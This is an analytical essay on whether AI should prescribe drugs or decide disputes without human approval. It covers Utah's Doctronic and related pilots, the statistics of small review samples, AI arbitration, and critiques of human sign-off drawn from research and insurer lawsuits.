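People who want to let AI act alone usually start with cases where no professional is available. A patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets and has no regular doctor may wait weeks for an appointment and go without the drug in the meantime. A landlord with a $900 claim may never hire a lawyer, because the fee would exceed the claim. If the alternative to software is a long delay or no service, a rule that requires a professional to approve every decision protects people from the software's mistakes but exposes them to the harm of waiting or going without help.

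Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic make this argument about prescriptions. The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, promotes it to state legislatures, and some legal scholars have made a similar case about courts.

### The argument for tested autonomy

A shortage of doctors doesn't by itself justify using software, since a state could also let more people prescribe. In a proposal that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to its agreement with the company, Doctronic says Utah has already extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others, but patients still struggle to get renewals.

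Supporters also argue that routine decisions mostly follow rules. According to Doctronic, clinicians who question a patient before renewing a long-term drug often use a guideline's standard questions. Software can ask these questions at any hour and check every answer against the guideline. But somebody has to notice when a case is no longer routine, and that may take the judgment the rules were supposed to replace.

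Supporters also argue that authority should follow tested performance. A new doctor gets a licence after passing exams and working under supervision, and they think software should gain independence in a similar way, one task at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pilots that begin under supervision and move out of it "on evidence, not on schedule". The office requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI. He wants common standards to protect patients, so the comparison appeals to cautious people as well as to companies.

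In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argued that regulators should compare Doctronic with ordinary practice. A doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent test results. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, using only the pharmacy's own records. It would be odd to hold the software to a higher standard than the doctor or the pharmacist.

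The office then concedes much of the other side's case. A pharmacist may remember the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, while a chatbot can do neither. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the observation that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but the pharmacist can. The office also accepts that a full medical history matters most in the long-term care of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

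### How Utah gave its permission

Utah lets AI prescribe through a contract. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 149, which created the AI office and let it set up regulatory sandboxes in any industry, but did not itself give AI the power to prescribe. Both the office and the agency that regulates the profession must sign the contract.

In the October 2025 agreement with Doctronic, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take enforcement action over renewals that the software authorizes under the agreed terms. The promise covers one company and one task for 12 months, and the office can end it at any time. Injured patients keep their legal remedies, and Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for the system.

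A state cannot waive federal law, so Doctronic is relying partly on federal regulators not intervening, which could change with policy in Washington. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically allowed AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The FDA had told Politico in January that the matter fell outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

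State officials have described the program in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the software autonomous and the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. In the same release, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the 2024 law, says the partnership reinforces the principle of "doctor, not device". His description fits the pilot's first phase, but the state hopes the software will later act autonomously.

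### How the Doctronic pilot works

A renewal costs the patient $4. After the identity and prescription checks, the chatbot asks about the drug, her allergies and any new medical events, and whether she has had the lab tests her condition requires. The software then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether a renewal is appropriate.

If a patient's answers conflict, or her condition seems to have changed, the software must pass the case to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist learns that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

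The list of about 190 drugs excludes all controlled substances but includes some drugs that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. It also proposed that the chatbot screen patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before every renewal, and that these patients see a physician after about 90 days.

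Review by doctors decreases in three phases:

- **Phase one.** A physician licensed in Utah approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The agreement set this phase at 250 patients in total, but the office has since changed the threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of medications.
- **Phase two.** The software sends renewals to the pharmacy itself. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every one afterwards.
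- **Phase three.** Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases the software escalated.

Fierce Healthcare and some other outlets place the 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every renewal in that phase too. The patient is already taking the drug, so a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can often still correct it before it does much harm. If the doctor reads only one renewal in ten, the other nine patients don't get that protection.

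A group of medications moves to phase two only with the office's approval. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's first term ends in late October 2026, and the office says any continuation requires a new decision. If the pilot ended in phase one, Utah would have tested the software's recommendations without testing autonomy.

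### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. News reports gave two figures for how often physicians agreed with the renewals, 91% and 97%, and both are correct.

The first physician thought 91% of the recommended renewals were appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. The first physician approved about 66 of these, the second approved about four more, and both wanted more information in about two.

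The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor because a second physician reviewed a case only when the first had disagreed with the AI. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals the first had approved, some would presumably have asked for more information, and the agreement rate could have fallen. The 91% figure better measures how one doctor's judgment compares with the software's.

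Both figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case on the information the chatbot had collected, so neither measures how often the chatbot failed to ask the right question.

The argument for the pilot depends on better access to treatment, but there is no good evidence yet that the pilot has improved it. In an update at about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

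### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected on medical grounds that every refill is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. Without that reassessment, the patient might stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

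The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office said a physician was still approving every renewal and several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They noted that the board's role was advisory and said it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

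The reply is convincing on immediate danger, because a patient in phase one has a doctor's approval, as she would elsewhere. It is a weaker answer to the board's medical objection, which concerns what happens later. If a patient would do better on a different drug, the software can at most detect this and refer her to a doctor, and it may have no reason to if she reports no problems. The required visits to a clinician help if they are frequent enough.

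The board did gain some influence over later decisions. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. The office says outside evaluators will also vet new proposals.

The dispute also led the office to consider whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record. The prescription history it uses shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney test results or a new diagnosis. In its May memorandum, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and ask those who decline both why. The office rejected a strict requirement, partly because 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

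The office also reasoned that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, but this is hard to reconcile with two drugs on the list. The memorandum describes recent kidney results as relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug, and proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The case for requiring the record is stronger for drugs like these than the office acknowledged.

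### Later pilots

Utah has since approved several more pilots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that treat conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not for antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled substances. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A third company, August AI, has a pilot for refills.

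Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its software makes the first treatment decision. The company announced Utah's authorization on 5 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and photograph their faces. The software scores the acne and chooses one of eight approved creams and gels, according to Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*. It may not prescribe oral drugs, and some patients, including those who are pregnant, cannot use it. Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review* reports that two physicians review each early prescription and that Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

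| Pilot | What the AI may do | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | Assess acne and prescribe a cream or gel | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

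Under Legion's terms, the software passes only if physicians agree with it more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, so five disagreements in the first 250 requests would be too many. Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of measurement but sets no minimum. If the state counted agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's standard, and the more generous 97% would also miss it.

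Nolla says its acne-prescribing software agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. He wants to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control prescriptions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects to any AI tool practising medicine autonomously.

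Acne is a sensible place to start because the wrong cream usually does little harm. In KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, Fadul argues that dermatologists' time would be better spent on melanoma, and Nolla puts the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah at 61 days. But an initial prescription requires a diagnosis, and the office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. Its guidance describes a clinician reviewing diagnostic work before it changes anyone's care. In Nolla's pilot, a clinician does this for every patient only in the first stage.

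The program is still growing. Another company, Expect Fitness, may use AI to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. Two large hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### What 250 reviews can prove

A sample of 250 renewals is too small to establish that serious errors are very rare, even if independent doctors review every case and find none.

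Let p be the true rate of serious errors. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 250 are free of serious error is (1 − p)^250. When p is 1%, that chance is about 8%, so a system that makes a serious mistake once in every 100 renewals would still pass about one time in 12. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which value of p would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

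(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

If n cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows what this limit means if the software goes on to handle 100,000 renewals.

| Reviews with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals |
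|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | Up to 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Up to 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. No one knows how many serious errors doctors would make in the same 100,000 renewals, so 1,200 might be worse than ordinary care or better. Still, to rule out more than ten serious errors, a state would need about 30,000 reviews that found none, far more than any of Utah's pilots requires before the software may act alone.

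Requiring 250 reviews in each medication group is better than requiring 250 overall, but a group can contain dozens of drugs. If a drug accounts for 2% of its group's renewals, doctors will review about five of them. By the same calculation, five reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 45% for that drug.

A test can also miss rare dangers. If one request in 500 comes from a woman who has become pregnant while taking a drug that can injure a fetus, there is a 61% chance that a test of 250 requests includes no such patient. In that case, a program that approved every request without asking any questions would make no mistake of this kind. Companies can partly solve this by testing the program on thousands of simulated patients with known dangers, although a simulated patient may describe her symptoms more clearly than a real one.

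The calculation also depends on each case adding new information. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug. The state now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. If a woman with kidney disease renews three drugs, the chatbot may make the same mistake about her condition in all three renewals or in none.

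Finally, the software may change after the test. Pavelle's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its escalations overcautious. That could help patients, but regulators would then learn less about the new version from reviews of the old one. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that vendors may change a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. A cautious regulator would restart the count after any change that makes the software less likely to escalate a case.

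Supporters can fairly answer that evidence continues to accumulate after the first phase. If the software issued 100,000 renewals and doctors checked a random 10% and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.03%. That is strong evidence that a state could hardly get from a small trial. But by then the software would have issued 90,000 renewals that no doctor had checked, so patients would bear the risk while the state collected the evidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are and what those patients would have had otherwise.

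### Why agreement with a doctor is not proof

Even 30,000 reviews would mostly measure agreement between the software and a physician, and both can miss the same problem. If a patient does not mention that she now takes ibuprofen every day, both may approve her blood-pressure drug, and the pilot would count their agreement as a success.

Doctronic's best-known figure has a similar weakness. The company compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so in many cases the system and the clinician recommended the same treatment for different diagnoses. Both co-founders co-wrote the study. The study also tested urgent care, whereas the pilot concerns chronic disease, where a patient's history matters more. Oskowitz's claim that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human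 doctor" goes far beyond this evidence.

A better test would have outside doctors review the patient's full record, talk to the patient themselves, and decide each case before seeing the AI's answer. Better still, a state could randomly assign willing patients to the chatbot or the usual renewal process, then compare hospital visits, side effects and missed doses over the following year. That would measure whether patients do better with the chatbot, which supporters say should decide the question. Utah plans to track safety outcomes and whether patients take their drugs, but without a comparison group it will struggle to tell whether the software affected either one.

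### Arbitration and the robot judge

In his 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that society should judge an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produces them. He imagines a contest in which evaluators compare opinions by a computer and by human judges without knowing who wrote which. If the computer does at least as well as an ordinary judge, he sees little reason not to use it as a judge.

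Such a test is harder to trust than a medical one. Doctors can eventually tell from a patient's kidney function whether the renewal was safe, but there may be no later event that shows who deserved the deposit. The evaluators would have to rely largely on how persuasive each opinion was, and language models can write persuasively for either side. A fair test would at least have to give the evaluators the whole file, so they could notice when an opinion left out the photograph of the stained carpet.

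The American Arbitration Association has come closest to putting the idea into practice. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely through documents. The association developed the software using more than 1,500 past construction awards. Each side uploads its claims and evidence. The software summarizes the arguments, lets the parties correct the summary, then weighs the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

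Despite its name, the product keeps a human in the loop, so it could show that AI makes arbitration cheaper but not that AI can safely decide disputes alone. A model trained on past awards also learns what arbitrators usually decide, including any common mistakes.

Both parties have to agree to use the service, which answers much of the objection about legitimacy. Letting them correct the summary is also an advantage, because parties before a human judge often can't tell whether she has understood their arguments until she rules. But consent means less if one side had little choice. Two large builders can choose the service freely after a dispute arises, while a small subcontractor may have to accept it in a standard contract to get the work.

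Consent also cannot override the law on who may arbitrate. France requires a domestic arbitrator to be a natural person, and California's SB 574 bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision to generative AI.

Estonia offers no evidence on whether AI judges work, although their supporters and critics often cite it as a country that has already gone further. The story comes from a March 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" to decide claims of less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human. Newspapers and law journals repeated it for years, sometimes as if the system were already running. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that Estonia had no such project and no ambition to replace judges with AI. It was looking at automating procedural steps, including parts of the payment order process, which handles uncontested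 debts.

### Bills that would give AI authority to prescribe

Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by the state to prescribe it. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it. Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023, and neither has become law.

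The bill would only remove a federal obstacle to AI prescribing and leave each state to decide whether to allow it, although news stories often describe it as letting AI prescribe. It is stricter than Utah's approach in that it requires FDA authorization, whereas Utah's agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain whatever federal permits it needs. The bill does not specify how many cases a doctor must review first, so the FDA or the states would have to decide how much testing is enough.

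State legislatures could use the Cicero Institute's model bill to grant AI authority by statute, so that a company would not have to depend on a temporary agreement with regulators.

A statute would give companies more certainty and have elected legislators make the choice in public, which might have spared Utah some of its dispute with the medical board. But a statute would also be harder to reverse. Utah's office can remove a drug from Doctronic's list within weeks, as it did with flecainide, or cancel the pilot without giving a reason. If a legislature wrote the drug list or the testing threshold into law, correcting a mistake could take until its next session. A state that wants to grant permanent authority would do better to put the general permission in law and let a regulator withdraw it for individual drugs when the evidence changes.

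## The case that a human signature is a weak safeguard

Utah's pilots compare the software with the doctors who review it, and California's AB 1979 relies on a clinician to oversee the software. Both assume that the reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one. Some critics doubt this but do not conclude that software should act alone. They want the organization that buys a tool to show that it works, and that people can supervise it, before using it on a patient or litigant.

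### Green's argument against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official may overrule the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

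Green argues that none of these forms of oversight gives reliable protection. Rules against solely automated decisions encourage token approvals. Letting officials overrule the software helps only if they do so when it is wrong, and most of the research he reviews found that people are bad at choosing when to overrule it. Meaningful involvement usually means understanding the tool and weighing all the evidence, which people struggle to do even after training.

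He thinks the task itself is partly to blame. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then they ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This reasoning is strong for a risk score but weaker for a prescription chatbot, because a doctor may know something about the patient that the chatbot's questions didn't cover, and a clinic may have bought the software because it was cheap.

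Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making poor tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges at sentencing consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required judges to use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge.

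The rules also shift blame onto junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did poor work, but they had not chosen the system. Scholars call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

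Green would therefore require the agency to show in a written report that the tool is accurate and fair, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that experiments support any human review it plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. But where a decision needs little discretion and the tool has proved trustworthy, he would let the software make most or all of the decisions.

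Under this test, a judge would probably still decide the deposit dispute, because deciding how much to charge for a carpet stain takes discretion. Routine prescription renewals might eventually qualify for automation. AB 1979 would do badly because it requires no evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

The proposal suits governments better than private clinics and insurers, because no city council approves their purchases. Green also relies on examples to argue that oversight rules encourage bad tools. He does not compare what agencies bought with and without such rules, so this claim is plausible but unproven.

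### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

A law can also fail because nobody has decided what role the human should play. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles, and one person may have several.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit a general recommendation to the case, counteract bias |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails |
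| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
| Accountability | Bear the liability or the blame |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human in the job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

The physician who approves 50 renewals with one click fills the accountability role, because the medical board can discipline her, and she keeps her job. But she corrects nothing and hardly slows the process. Whether the clinic's arrangement works therefore depends on which role the legislature wanted her to fill, which AB 1979 does not specify.

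Some of the reviewer's roles also conflict. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges from an ultrasound that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her choice, and the patient suffers if the software was right. A doctor who will be blamed for disagreeing has a reason to agree, so accountability can make her worse at correcting errors.

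Crootof and colleagues also criticize the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. They want legislators to regulate the whole system, including the person's working conditions. A reviewer whose job is to correct errors needs time and the patient's record, while one whose job is to protect a tenant's dignity needs to listen to the tenant, and how often she catches the model's mistakes matters less. Price has since applied the argument to medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he thinks current oversight leaves too much to the individual clinician.

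Legislators have a practical reason to be vague about the purpose of review, since people who disagree about it can still vote for the same rule. But without a clear purpose, nobody can judge afterwards whether the rule has worked.

### Signed denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Critics of human sign-off often cite two American health insurers. Neither insurer's tool was generative AI, and no court has yet upheld the allegations in the lawsuits against them at trial.

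Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the company accepts the diagnosis on a claim as a reason for the test or treatment. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that the company applied it after patients had received the care. A lawsuit against Cigna alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

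Software compares two codes well, so a doctor adds almost nothing by comparing them herself. She could help by reading the patient's record to see whether the test was needed anyway, but that takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports that, according to the complaint, the software estimates a discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks, although a physical therapist noted that his muscles were still paralyzed and weak. He lost his appeal, stayed in the nursing facility until he died about a year later, and paid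 roughly $150,000.

The plaintiffs say employees had to follow the forecast or face discipline. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. If staff worked to that target, they had little freedom to disagree with the software, whatever their qualifications. UnitedHealthcare told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make its coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care.

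The complaint says that about 0.2% of patients who were refused coverage appealed, and that about 90% of those who appealed won. The second figure is the best known in the case, but it is misleading to call it a 90% error rate. Out of 100,000 patients refused coverage, about 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won. Patients with strong claims are probably more likely to appeal, so these results tell us little about the other 99,800. The low appeal rate does show that a right to appeal protects few people if hardly anyone uses it.

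In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the claims against UnitedHealth. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the company's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth says medical directors did review the named plaintiffs' insurance claims. The case may therefore depend on whether a physician who reviews a denial has made the decision, a question the state insurance laws leave open.

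In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). UnitedHealth must also hand over documents on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, but not the source code. The court left for later the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. A 2024 Senate report cited in the order found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the tool, in 2019. The timing suggests that they may have contributed to the increase, but other policies may have changed too.

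According to *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine on 1 September 2026. The doctrine generally bars customers from seeking damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. It matters here because the plaintiffs say they overpaid for insurance that promised review by people, as *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains. The court's May timetable gave them until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and set a trial for about December 2027. These dates may have moved, since Georgetown Law's case tracker lists several later scheduling orders.

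### The Lancet's "symbolic reassurance"

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to clinical care, arguing that human-in-the-loop oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three connected reasons. Clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question what the software tells them. AI can spread existing inequalities at a scale that no single doctor could. And oversight rules are written for one neutral reviewer, who is badly placed to notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

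The last two reasons would hold even if every doctor had an hour for each case. If a tool underestimates pain in older immigrant women, a doctor who sees three such patients in a month is unlikely to notice the pattern, however carefully she reviews each case.

The article proposes treating AI output as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. A community board with good data could find the pattern that the doctor missed. But it would not help a patient whose prescription is wrong today, so it can only supplement individual review. The article adds that in poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous caseloads, rules that depend on a human always being available are unrealistic and may increase risk.

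Other critics are more hopeful about the individual reviewer. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen write that human judgment can protect patients if the conditions for meaningful review are met and the reviewer has a practical way to intervene.

### What a flawed reviewer can still do

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still want the signature, because even a poor reviewer can be useful. If software makes a serious mistake in 1% of renewals and a tired doctor catches only 30% of those mistakes, she still reduces the number in 100,000 renewals from 1,000 to 700. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors.

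However, reviewers also create mistakes by overruling correct outputs. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. In the example, the doctor does more harm than good if she wrongly overturns more than about three in every 1,000 correct renewals. That threshold treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not in practice. A doctor who wrongly stops a renewal usually causes a delay and a phone call, so she can be cautious without doing much harm. A judge who wrongly overrules a recommendation to release someone puts that person in jail. Green's evidence that judges often do this is therefore a weaker objection to reviewing prescriptions.

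His argument about poor tools is harder to answer. Suppose the clinic would have insisted on software with a 1% error rate if no doctor were checking, but accepts a 2% rate because one is. If the doctor catches three in ten errors, 1.4% of renewals are still wrong, which is worse for patients than the better software with no doctor.

The insurance cases also give defenders of human review some support. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that when patients appealed naviHealth-processed refusals of skilled-nursing care, insurers reversed 97% of them. The appealed cases were probably the strongest, but they show that people do overturn bad decisions when a patient objects and someone looks again.

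Defenders also argue that a named person gives the patient or litigant someone to challenge. An essay on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, applies this legitimacy argument to government agencies as well as courts. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, where the Supreme Court held in 1936 that the official who decides a matter must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift it first. The ruling supports having a human decision-maker, but an official who signs without considering the evidence would not satisfy it.

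In workshops described in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, people with Parkinson's disease strongly preferred AI that clinicians oversee, and one said it was good to know "that someone is supervising the decision". If a doctor approves the AI's output without reading it, such patients are reassured by supervision that didn't happen.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

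Researchers can give reviewers cases with known mistakes and measure how many errors they catch and how many they add. The results will differ between a doctor who has ten minutes to review a case and one who has ten seconds, so no single experiment can show whether human review works in general.

It is harder to find out whether review rules lead organizations to buy worse tools. Researchers could compare insurers in states with strict and lenient rules, but they would need accuracy data that companies rarely publish. Records of individual decisions may also be incomplete. Jennifer Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a denial, but far fewer can show the data and recommendation that person saw. She was writing for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem,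 though the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth have needed a court order to get documents about UnitedHealth's tool.

Evidence cannot settle the argument from legitimacy, which says that a tenant is owed a hearing by a judge. But people who accept that argument should still care whether the judge reads the file, because a judge who only signs does not give the tenant that hearing.

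## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The value of human review depends on how many bad AI outputs reviewers catch and how many good ones they make worse. People who want to reserve decisions for professionals expect reviewers to catch most mistakes. Critics of human sign-off doubt this, as do people who would let tested AI systems act without review. Researchers have measured both rates in experiments, mostly in medicine and mostly on cases where no patient was waiting for the answer.

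### When review removes more errors than it adds

From the previous section, the error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. So review lowers the error rate only if e is greater than w/(c + w).

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 100 wrong. A doctor who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct drafts leaves 60 errors and adds 18, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.8%. Then the clinic buys a better model that gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong. The doctor, who now has less reason to be suspicious, catches 30% of the errors and still wrongly changes 2% of the correct drafts. She leaves seven errors and adds about 20, so the error rate is 2.7% with review and 1% without it. If she catches 30% of errors and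 wrongly changes 2% of correct drafts, review reduces errors only when the model is wrong more than 6.25% of the time.

This calculation counts all errors as equally serious, so it can make letting good software act alone look better than it is. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrongly changed draft, review is worthwhile when kec is greater than (1 − e)w. In the second example, k would have to be at least about 6.6. Renewing a drug that can injure a fetus for a patient who has become pregnant is surely more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary phone call, so the same doctor could increase the number of errors and still make patients safer.

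The formula makes other simplifications. It treats every output as either right or wrong, and it assumes that a reviewer who notices a mistake will find the right answer. It also uses one average for c, although a reviewer has almost no chance of catching an error when she doesn't have the evidence in front of her.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that allows a fairly direct estimate of all three numbers. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and with a two-week gap between the rounds. The software displayed its confidence next to each diagnosis. The researchers had shown the clinicians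 examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

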